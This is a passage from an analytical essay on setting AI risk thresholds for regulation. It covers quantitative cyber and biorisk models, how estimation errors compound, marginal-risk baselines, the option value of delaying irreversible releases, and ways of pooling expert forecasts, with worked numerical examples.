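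This disagreement would greatly affect where a regulator sets the trigger. Suppose the regulator wanted to keep the chance of success at the malware step below 40%. Group A's average passes 40% on the second puzzle (42 minutes), dips just below it on the third and reaches 58% on the fourth. Group B's average is still only 33% on the fourth. On Group A's view, the trigger belongs at a model that can solve a 42-minute puzzle, but on Group B's, even a model that can solve a four-hour puzzle is within the limit.

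More puzzles would not settle the matter, because the experts disagreed about what solving puzzles shows. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a realistic task with and without an AI model. Uplift studies are slower and more expensive than benchmarks, and each result applies to only one model.

### Nine models of cyberattack

In December 2025 Murray's group at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, extended the approach to whole attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the procedure. The researchers choose a harm scenario, break it into parts, and estimate each part as it would be without AI. They then choose tests that bear on each part, ask experts how the estimates change as a model passes harder tests, and combine the answers. The basic sum is

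expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of several steps. The experts estimate each step's probability assuming the attacker completed the previous one, and they give a range as well as a best guess. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times, which produces a spread of possible damage instead of a single number.

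To check their reviewers, the researchers also sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities for the world without AI, three of which they had deliberately falsified. He objected to all three. This was only one reviewer, but the result suggests that an expert can at least spot a badly wrong estimate of ordinary cybercrime. Nobody can run the same check on estimates for models that do not exist yet.

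*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one, a ransomware attack on a small business. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates, one for each of the model's ten parts at each of five levels of AI ability. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts, and one human expert looked over its answers for anything implausible.

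The best AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, but this is weak evidence that AI makes those attacks less harmful. The simulated experts did suggest that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than those estimated for a world without AI, leaving out some of the very high values, and this alone lowers the average.

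The researchers could compare human and simulated experts only on the small-business scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, and the humans' estimate of how much AI raised the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The other eight results rest on simulated experts alone, so they may well be too low.

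The human experts also disagreed among themselves, especially about quantities and about the most capable future systems. Their average for total risk was higher than three quarters of the simulated outcomes because a few very high values pulled it up. If a regulator uses this method to set a limit on expected damage, whether a model passes may depend on the values the experts know least about.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and given the tenfold gap, they are clearly right. The numbers are still useful because other people can check them. If such a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but the yearly figures hardly change, someone has to find the faulty estimate. No one can check a developer's claim that an AI model "significantly" increases risk in this way.

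### How the errors multiply

The invented example needed four estimates: the number of attempts, and the chances of getting in, building working malware and doing the damage. Suppose each could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. If all four are wrong by that much in the same direction, the combined error is a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The regulator's central estimate was 0.01 attacks a year, so the true rate could be anywhere from about four attacks every five years to one every 8,100 years.

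She would have to be very unlucky to make four large errors in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some of them will cancel out. Suppose she is 90% sure that each estimate is within a factor of 3 of the truth, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where three times too high is as likely as three times too low. The combined error then grows with the square root of the number of steps:

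3^√4 = 3² = 9.

She can therefore be 90% sure that the total is within a factor of 9, or between one attack every 11 years and one every 900 years.

But the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. An expert who overestimates how much AI helps with malware will probably also overestimate how much it helps with breaking in. The December method accounts for part of this correlation by drawing a complete set of estimates from one expert at a time, which keeps each expert's estimates together. It doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people. If the errors are partly correlated, the regulator's 90% range spans a factor of between 9 and 81.

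This uncertainty also affects the trigger. Suppose two of her estimates are each three times too low, so that there are 60 attempts a year instead of 20, and 30% of them get in instead of 10%. The chance of an attack without AI is then about 9% a year, and an AI model would add a full percentage point by raising the success rate for malware from 25% to 28%. If the same two estimates are three times too high, the chance without AI is only about 0.1%, and even a model that made malware succeed every time would add just a third of a point. Depending on which is true, the trigger should be set at a small amount of help to criminals, or there should be no trigger at all.

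### How large a safety margin should be

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends that thresholds include a safety margin for uncertainty about both the risk and the safeguards. It favours thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and err on the side of safety. It also warns that for rare or new kinds of disaster, a risk estimate may give a very broad range instead of a clear cutoff.

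The regulator's margin of 15 points covered error in the test and progress before the next one. She can estimate both fairly well, by repeating the test and by watching how quickly scores rise. The margin didn't cover errors in the risk model, which are much larger. To guard against attacks being nine times more common than she thinks, she would have to set the trigger at the score that corresponds to a 28% success rate for malware. The experts in the Cybench workshop thought that models had passed that point by early 2025.

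A margin wide enough to cover every plausible error would catch nearly every capable model, including harmless ones. How much of the uncertainty the regulator should cover depends on how much harm false alarms and misses would do. She can also use a smaller margin if she tests more often, because models have less time to improve between tests.

### Added risk and its shifting baseline

The regulator limited a model's marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds, rather than the total risk of an attack. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer this where AI makes an existing danger worse, as with cyberattacks. They would state the added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. For a danger that could not exist without AI, such as a system that escapes human control, the added risk and the total risk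 are the same.

Measuring added risk requires a baseline, which could be a world without AI, the models already on sale, or the models that competitors are about to release. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 1% without AI and the limit is again one percentage point. A company releases a model that raises the chance to 1.8%, which is allowed. The next model raises it to 2.6%. If the baseline includes the first model, the second adds only 0.8 points and is also allowed. After five such models the yearly chance is 5%, so the total increase is four times the limit even though every developer has followed the rule.

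Comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models makes the problem worse. If a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, a company can argue that its own adds almost no risk, and the rival can say the same. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company might then act recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

A fixed baseline would prevent this. The December 2025 cyber study uses one, a world in which attackers get no significant help from AI. But a regulator who kept using it for years could block a new model that is no more dangerous than ones anyone can already download, which would protect no one. The baseline also becomes harder to estimate over time, because new crime figures increasingly include attacks that used AI. To address these problems, a regulator could set two limits, one on what each model adds to today's risk and another on the total increase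 since a fixed date. The limit on the total would have stopped the third of the five models at the latest, though its developer could fairly complain that earlier models had used up most of the allowance.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in 2026 with its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, uses capability thresholds. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can independently discover unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or if it can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

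In August, before it had finished testing, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It based this on a preliminary internal evaluation that showed large advances in cybersecurity and in coding with little supervision. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before release. The company thus applied a safety margin by tightening its controls while a lower classification was still possible. It had done the same in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

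The final classification followed within weeks. *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reported at the start of September that OpenAI had placed Astra at the Critical level. Zero-days are vulnerabilities still unknown to the software's maker, so finding them is direct evidence of the ability the threshold describes. It is better evidence than a puzzle score, and Group B's objection that puzzles are too tidy has much less force against it. But a regulator can't tell from it how many attacks will follow or how much damage they will do, and the definition of Critical contains no probability of harm.

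OpenAI still gave some users access to such abilities after crossing the threshold. According to its November 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Cyber*, the company trained a separate model to find exploitable vulnerabilities and develop fixes for them, and was expanding access for trusted defenders. A full risk model would have to count the attacks these defenders prevent as well as those criminals carry out with AI.

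Outside testers have since examined Astra too. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models had to take over a simulated company network with strengthened security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. A setup error had given both models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers intended, though no passwords. The results are therefore weak evidence about the chance of getting into a network, a separate step in the regulator's model, and much stronger evidence about what happens afterwards. A real attacker would also have to get round OpenAI's safeguards and avoid or outpace any security staff watching the network.

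An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed the same test on every attempt. The regulator in the invented example set her trigger 15 points early because she assumed that scores rise gradually from one model to the next. On this test, results went from no successes to a success in every completed run, so that margin would have given no warning before Astra.

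## How irreversible outcomes change the level

A regulator can judge how much risk justifies a rule by comparing the cost of the rule with the harm it prevents. Suppose the rule costs C a year, the harm has a yearly probability p and would cause a loss L, and the rule averts a share e of it. The rule is worth its cost when

p × L × e > C,

so the lowest probability that justifies the rule is C/(L × e). AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a post from a Washington think tank, the American Enterprise Institute, uses much the same test. It defines risk as probability times magnitude, and asks that managing a harm cost less than the loss expected from it.

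Suppose a new AI capability raises the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people by 1.2 percentage points, about the increase that experts forecast in one survey. If the regulator values each life at $2.2 million and counts no other damage, the loss from such an epidemic is $220 billion. Removing the added risk entirely is worth 0.012 × $220 billion, or $2.64 billion a year. At $11 million per life, the loss is $1.1 trillion, and removing the risk is worth $13.2 billion a year.

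The value per life also changes the trigger probability. For a rule that costs $1 billion a year and averts half the risk, the trigger is about 0.9% a year at the lower value and 0.18% at the higher one. Two regulators who agree completely about AI could therefore set triggers that differ by a factor of five.

The formula treats each year's decision separately. The regulator can repeal a mistaken rule next year, or adopt one she wrongly went without. Deaths in the meantime cannot be undone, but her later choices remain open. The formula misleads her when this year's choice prevents her from choosing again next year, as when she allows a developer to publish a model's weights.

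### What it is worth to wait

Suppose, again for illustration, that releasing a model brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but with probability q it also causes an irreversible loss of 20. If the regulator must choose between releasing the model now and never releasing it, release is worth 2 − 20q on average, which is positive when q is below 10%.

Now suppose that waiting one period reveals whether the model is dangerous. If it is safe, she allows the release and society gains 1 in the second period. If it is dangerous, she blocks it and society gains nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 1 − q, and releasing now is better only if

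2 − 20q > 1 − q, which means q < 1/19, or about 5.3%.

At q = 8%, for example, releasing now is worth 0.4 on average, so a regulator who compared it only with a permanent ban would allow it. Waiting is worth 0.92. The difference of 0.52 is the option value of waiting.

If she would learn nothing by waiting, the limit returns to 10%, because she would face the same gamble one period later with half the benefit gone.

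Most real delays fall between these cases. Waiting loses 1 when it turns up no danger, and it saves 18 when it exposes a dangerous model (the loss of 20 less the two periods of benefit). If waiting exposes a dangerous model with probability s and never raises a false alarm, the limit is 1/(19 × s). With an 80% chance of exposure, the limit is about 6.6%. With a 50% chance, the formula gives 10.5%, but a permanent ban is already better than release above 10%, so the limit stays at 10%. In this example, then, a pause for tests that catch only half of dangerous models isn't worthwhile. This is a serious problem for any delay that relies on today's tests, because they predict a model's behaviour in the world poorly.

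Learning lowers the limit only because the harm is irreversible. Suppose instead that a dangerous model does harm worth 10 in each period it stays in use, and that the regulator can stop the harm by withdrawing the model. She will know whether the model is dangerous after one period whether or not she allows the release, so she can judge the first period by itself. The benefit is 1 and the expected harm is 10q, so the limit is again 10%.

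The option to wait lowers the limit for immediate release more when a technology will be useful for a long time. With ten periods of benefit and an irreversible loss of 100, release is still better than a permanent ban if the probability of the loss is below 10%. But waiting one period gives up only a tenth of the benefits instead of half, so the limit for immediate release drops to 1/91, or about 1.1%.

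Delay can also do permanent damage. If waiting permanently forfeits 0.5, perhaps because a research team moves abroad and stays there, then waiting is worth only 0.5 − q. The limit for the original two-period example then rises from 5.3% to 1.5/19, or about 7.9%. If waiting forfeits 0.9, the limit returns to 10% because the irreversible loss from delay completely cancels the option value.

To turn such a limit into a trigger level, the regulator needs to know how the probability of harm rises with the quantity she measures. Suppose it rises steadily from 5% for a model that scores 40 on some test to 10% for one that scores 60. The trigger would then be a score of 60 for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, where the developer can withdraw it, and about 41 for a model with open weights. The same test can therefore need two trigger levels, depending on how the developer plans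 to release the model.

### Forests and factories

Economists first worked out this argument for wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict an activity when its effects are uncertain and irreversible. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. In the basic model, a planner must decide whether to develop a forest now or keep it for another period. Development is permanent, and the forest's future value is still unknown. A planner who relies only on the average of the forest's possible future values will develop too readily, because she ignores that she could decide later with better information.

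Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the corresponding argument for companies in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm may do better to delay building a factory that looks profitable today, because the price of its product could fall and the firm couldn't recover the construction cost. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argues that the two models are formally equivalent. In both, option value is the average result of choosing after the facts are known, minus the average result of the choice that looks best beforehand. It is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the decision maker being averse to risk. A later analysis by Christian Traeger, cited in OECD's *Quasi-option value*, finds the two kinds of option value distinct but related. Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only if the decision maker learns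 by waiting.

Even then, the prospect of learning doesn't always justify more caution. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich examined this in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), using a model in which damage builds up over time. People who expect better information later also expect to manage the risk better, which is a reason to accept more of it now. Leaving irreversibility aside, they find that expected learning justifies more precaution today only if people's prudence (how strongly they save against an uncertain future) is more than twice their aversion to risk. The two-period example avoids this complication because it uses plain averages and an all-or-nothing release.

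Few researchers have measured how much option value matters, and their results differ widely. One study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, summarised by OECD, found that option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest is worth. A survey of 158 people about improving the water at Clear Lake in Iowa suggested that they valued the chance to learn for another year at more than 75% of what they would pay on average. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that option value will dominate her decision, and getting L right may matter more.

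### A model of slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the argument to technologies such as generative AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If the disaster happens, each sector already using the new technology has some chance of being unable to switch back. The damage grows in proportion to the technology's capability, and in the main version of the model it exceeds the technology's benefits.

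Society learns about the risk simply as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. The best policy is therefore to adopt slowly at first and speed up later, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

In their numerical example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology when disaster strikes cannot switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology's productivity grows 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 3.8%.

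A better technology may spread more slowly because the damage grows along with its capability. More of the benefit also lies in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller part of the total, as in the ten-period example above. When damage is small compared with output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

The long delays also depend on the chosen numbers. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster lower the probability only from 20% to about 8%, and 40 years lower it to about 3%. The two technologies start out equally productive, so after ten years at 2.6% growth the new one is only about 6% better. Under those assumptions, waiting gives up little output. It would give up far more if the technology were already much better than what it replaces, or if a few years of research could settle whether it is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on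 their assumptions and that the true values are hugely uncertain.

Their other main finding, which holds more generally, is that a company that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early. The regulator could correct this with a tax set separately for each sector, with higher rates where switching back is less likely and where more of the damage falls on others. A single tax can slow adoption in every sector but can't change which sector adopts first. If the sectors most dangerous to society are also the most profitable for companies, the regulator may do better to bar the new technology from those sectors until a set date.

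### Learning from use

Gans (2024) gives the main reply in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He points out that in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society can discover harm without using AI, which he calls lab learning. If harms appear only when people use a technology, delaying its adoption postpones both the harms and the evidence of them.

Gans compares the two kinds of learning in a two-period model. When adoption is reversible and society learns from use, the prospect of learning favours faster adoption. When adoption is irreversible, the effect depends on the regulator's starting belief. If she expects the benefits to exceed the harm, the prospect of learning makes her more cautious, as in the 5.3% example. But if she expects more harm than benefit and would otherwise have banned the technology, she may allow a little of it to learn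 from its use. With lab learning, the prospect of better information never speeds up adoption.

A small trial in the two-period example shows why a pessimist might allow some use. Suppose a release at a tenth of full scale brings a tenth of the benefit, risks a tenth of the loss and reliably reveals whether the model is dangerous. If the model is safe, society gains 0.1 in the first period and 1 in the second. If it is dangerous, society cannot undo the small release and ends up 1.8 worse off. The trial is better than a ban whenever q is below about 38%, nearly four times the limit for a full release. An immediate full release is the best option only when q is below 5.3%.

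Such a trial works only if a smaller release means a smaller loss. That is plausible for a chatbot tried in ten schools, but not for open weights, because anyone can copy a published file. The trial also has to have a good chance of revealing harm. Gans assumes that the chance of noticing harm equals the share of full adoption, so a trial at a tenth of full scale would miss it nine times out of ten.

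Which assumption is closer to the truth probably depends on the harm. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps novices with biology, but they will learn much less there about what happens to students' motivation when every classmate has a chatbot, which is close to one of Gans's examples. He is mostly concerned with harms such as misinformation and job losses, which he separates from catastrophic risk. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn, but leave the question to later work. The two models therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The case for waiting holds for a catastrophic harm that a laboratory can detect, but is weak for a gradual harm that appears only in use.

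Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning at once. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up a technology by a given date. The regulator sets the cap using what she has learned so far. The company may know more than she does, and is more inclined to take risks than society would like. If it scales up to the cap, it does what she would have chosen herself. If it stops short, it probably has or expects bad news, and its restraint is good for society too because nobody can reverse the scaling. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees a better result in the worst case. They also prove that, when the technology can take only a limited number of levels, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

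Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reached a related answer for a company's experiments with a risky technology, a fixed tax plus a hard quota. For AI, a speed limit might be a compute cap that rises on a schedule and stops rising if the evidence gets worse. The regulator still has to calculate the right path for the cap, which requires a starting probability that the technology is harmful. The guarantee protects her against a company with unknown motives and private information, but not against a bad estimate of that probability.

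### Choosing without a probability

Some regulators will feel unable to give a probability. They can still use the limits above, because they only need to judge whether the probability is above or below the limit. In the two-period example, a regulator who is confident that q is well above 5.3% should wait, even if she has no idea whether it is 8% or 30%. The decision is harder when her plausible range includes 5.3%, running from, say, 1% to 20%.

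The simplest rule that needs no probabilities is to choose the option with the best worst case. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each option with the choice the regulator would have made had she known the truth. An option's maximum regret is the most it could fall short of that choice, and she picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. The table applies both rules to the two-period example, assuming that waiting reveals the truth.

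| Choice | Result if safe | Result if dangerous | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2 | −18 | −18 | 18 |
| Wait one period | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Waiting and a permanent ban are equally good under the worst-case rule, but waiting is better under minimax regret because a permanent ban would give up a benefit of 2 if the model were safe.

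The rules disagree more sharply when the benefits are large. Suppose the benefit is 25 in each period, the loss is 60 and waiting is impossible. Release then gains 50 if the model is safe and loses 10 if it is dangerous. The worst-case rule forbids release, because losing 10 is worse than the 0 from a ban. Minimax regret allows it, because a ban could forgo 50 while release could lose only 10. That makes minimax regret the better rule for a regulator who also cares about lost benefits. But neither rule's answer changes with the chance of danger, whether it is one in two or one in a billion, so they suit only cases where she cannot tell those chances apart. Both also depend on which outcomes she lists, so anyone who can add a sufficiently terrible one can change the decision.

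Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies minimax regret to a narrower problem. An AI company must fix how it will divide its computing power between safety research, capability research and customers before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the cases Gan tests, the company loses little by committing early unless safety work also makes its AI models more capable. Gan still assumes the risk of catastrophe, using scenario values of 75% or 25% if the company goes at full speed. Both values lead to the same answer about whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power. This is a reason to check whether a disputed probability would change the decision before spending years estimating it.

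### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting under scientific uncertainty. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) presents a version that justifies strict control over the release of a new technology when its effects are uncertain and could be serious or irreversible. For example, drug makers must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. The paper also lists common criticisms, including that the principle can distort regulators' priorities, protect domestic companies from competition and stifle innovation.

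The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that every side of a decision carries risks, so a strong precautionary principle forbids regulation as well as the thing regulated. Blocking a medical AI system might leave some patients undiagnosed, and releasing it might harm others. People can follow the principle only by ignoring some of the risks.

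Nuclear power is a good example. According to the OECD's *The PP as a regulatory approach*, 409 reactors opened in the 32 years before the Chernobyl accident and only 194 in the three decades after it. Opponents invoked precaution, citing the risk of accidents and the unknowable future of nuclear waste. But countries without reactors often burned more fossil fuel, and the OECD asks whether, given what is now known about climate change, supporting nuclear power would have been the precautionary choice.

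Sunstein's objection defeats the principle as a general ban on risk, but not a narrower version of it. Nassim Taleb and colleagues, whom the OECD quotes, would apply the principle only to actions that could end in ruin, and would rule those out whatever the odds. The two-period example partly supports them. The limit falls towards zero as the irreversible loss grows, and is about one in a million for a loss of a million, but it never reaches zero for a finite loss. If inaction could also end in ruin, a rule that ignores the odds gives no basis for choosing between acting and not acting.

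A workable form of precaution therefore has to compare both kinds of mistake. The OECD mentions work by Farrow and Hayakawa that treats precaution as a calculation of option value, which can justify spending more on safety than the expected benefits alone would. This approach keeps the precautionary principle's main insight, that irreversible harm deserves extra weight, and makes it possible to calculate that weight, which is zero when there is no uncertainty or no irreversibility.

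### Costs of regulation that nobody can undo

Regulation can itself have irreversible effects. People lose benefits while they wait, and the prospect of a rule can also discourage inventors. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a legal change that could have extended product liability. Some of the missing inventions may only have been delayed, but others may never have been made.

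Rules can also entrench large companies. Suppose every developer must run a safety programme that costs $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that sells $10 billion a year and half of revenue for one that sells $20 million. If the small company closes, repealing the rule won't bring it back. The companies that remain have already paid for their programmes and may well defend the rule as a barrier to new rivals. This is one argument for revenue tests like California's.

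Bad rules can also last a long time. The newsletter *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI* points to the National Environmental Policy Act, which has required environmental reviews in the United States since 1970. The newsletter argues that the law's drawbacks were obvious almost from the beginning, yet governments made little effort to improve it for decades. This is a commentator's judgement, and the law's defenders would weigh its benefits differently. But a regulator who expects to repeal a mistaken rule easily is probably too optimistic, even if the rule has a review clause.

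Fears of this kind lead some writers to oppose new AI rules altogether. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes the libertarian case for "permissionless innovation", under which governments would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. It also cites Mario Draghi's review of European competitiveness, which urged the EU to concentrate on closing its innovation gap. Option value supports holding off on new rules if waiting has few drawbacks and regulators would learn a lot in the meantime. It supports regulating sooner if the harm might be permanent by the time the evidence is in. The OECD makes the same point about climate policy, where neither the money spent on cutting emissions nor a missed chance to prevent warming can be recovered.

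When developers move abroad, the country loses their business, and its rule no longer covers their models, which can still cause harm at home. In the cost-loss formula, the rule's cost rises and the share of the risk it averts falls. Suppose again that a rule costs $1 billion a year and averts half of a $220 billion risk, so that its trigger probability is about 0.9%. If departures raise the cost to $1.5 billion and reduce the share averted to a quarter, the trigger probability rises to about 2.7%. An agreement between countries would lower it again.

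The regulator can also choose a rule that gives up less during the wait. In the two-period example, waiting meant that nobody used the model for a whole period. Suppose instead that she lets the developer offer the model through its own servers but not release the weights, and that this preserves 0.8 of the first period's benefit without risking the irreversible loss. Waiting is then worth 1.8 − q, and publishing the weights immediately is better only if q is below 0.2/19, or about 1%. Assuming no such risk is optimistic, because people can misuse a hosted model and thieves can steal its weights. Still, the less benefit a delay gives up, the smaller the risk needed to justify it.

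## Expert forecasts as a baseline

A limit on tolerable risk only helps a regulator who has some idea how likely the harm is. If releasing a model is worthwhile below a 5.3% chance of irreversible harm, she needs to know whether the real chance is closer to 1% or 10%. When there are too few past cases to estimate this, she can ask experts and use their combined forecast as her baseline. How closely she should follow it depends on how the organisers collected it and how accurate similar forecasts have been.

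### How a structured elicitation runs

A structured elicitation begins with a question so precise that different answers must reflect different beliefs about the world, rather than different readings of the question. "Will AI cause an epidemic?" is too vague, because one expert may imagine a thousand deaths this decade and another a billion this century. "How likely is a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028?" is much better.

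Even careful organisers can misdescribe what a forecasting question measured. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting studies on large risks, launched a panel of AI experts in November 2025. It later revised *Introducing LEAP*, its introduction to the panel, because readers had found an error in how it framed one result. The question had asked forecasters to predict how the panel itself would later describe AI's progress. Expecting 30% of the panel to call progress rapid is different from giving rapid progress a 30% chance, because a forecaster may be sure that progress will be moderate and that 30% of her colleagues will misjudge it.

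Each expert then answers alone and in writing, so that nobody follows the most senior person. The organisers share the estimates and the reasons for them, the experts revise their answers, and the organisers pool the final answers into one number.

The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, keeps the experts anonymous. A facilitator circulates a summary of where they agree and why the outliers differ, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months. An American assessment of accident risks at five nuclear plants needed several hundred experts and several years.

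In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert researches the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and then a best guess. The group discusses the differences but doesn't have to reach a consensus. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers average these.

Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their performance on test questions whose answers the organisers know, or soon will, but the experts don't. Experts score well if the ranges they give contain the truth about as often as they claim and are reasonably narrow. Suppose one expert's 90% ranges contain the truth 18 times out of 20 and another's only 8 times, so the first gets nine times the weight. If the first puts a risk at 0.5% and the second puts it at 8%, the simple average is 4.25% but the weighted average is 1.25%.

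Cooke's method works best when the test questions resemble the question being forecast. Organisers can test ice-sheet specialists on recent ice-sheet measurements before asking them about sea levels. For an attack that nobody has ever carried out, they would have to test experts on ordinary crime or benchmark scores, and skill at answering those questions may not carry over.

### How pooling can decide the result

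Suppose three experts put a yearly risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and a rule applies if the risk is above 2%. The mean estimate, 3.7%, triggers the rule, but the median, 1%, does not.

A third way to pool the answers is the geometric mean of odds. The three probabilities correspond to odds of 1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. The cube root of 999 × 99 × 9 is about 96, so the pooled odds are 1 to 96, or a probability of 1.03%, which is also below the trigger. The table shows what happens when one expert gives a more extreme answer.

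| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 40% | 13.7% | 1% | 1.9% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.2% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest estimate and very little on the lowest. It is the right rule if the regulator thinks each expert is equally likely to have the correct number, because expected losses rise in proportion to probability. Using the median gives her a typical expert's estimate and limits the effect of a careless answer, but it also discards a well-founded warning from a minority. The geometric mean of odds treats 0.1% and 10% as about equally far from 1%, which makes sense if experts tend to be wrong by some factor in either direction. But one expert who is too confident that the risk is tiny can pull the result close to zero.

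A regulator should choose the rule for combining expert estimates before she sees them, because once she has seen them, choosing the rule also means choosing the result. She should also publish the individual estimates. When the mean and the median fall on opposite sides of the trigger, the decision depends on whether the most worried experts know something the others don't, and she can read their reasons to find out.

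### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) studied how large language models (LLMs) might change the risk of an epidemic. They asked 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths.

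In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, or about one every 330 years. The estimate rose to 1.5%, or one every 67 years, if an AI model could match the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The paper describes the generalists' results as similar.

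The study also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The safeguards would therefore remove about nine tenths of the added risk. If an epidemic costs $220 billion, the reduction of 0.85 percentage points is worth about $1.9 billion a year.

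Most of the experts expected models to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040. But OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025, within months of the survey. A regulator who accepted the experts' estimates should therefore have used a baseline of 1.5% rather than the more widely quoted 0.3%.

Both numbers should be treated with caution. *There is minimal quality data on expert concern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the researchers invited 1,500 experts and only 46 finished the survey, which could take 5 to 15 hours. People who worry about engineered epidemics may have been more willing to spend the time. The post's conclusion that the results should hardly change anyone's mind seems too strong, since the alternative is usually the opinion of whoever happens to be making the decision. But the low response is a good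 reason not to treat the median as the view of the whole field.

The study also asked only how likely an epidemic was to kill more than 100,000 people, not how many it would kill. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that a certain gain in novices' ability to make viruses, together with significant results in a study of how attackers would operate, could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%. It equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly 2 million deaths per epidemic. That is twenty times the survey's minimum, so a regulator who multiplied the survey's probability by 100,000 deaths could badly underestimate the loss.

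### Forecasts of a global catastrophe

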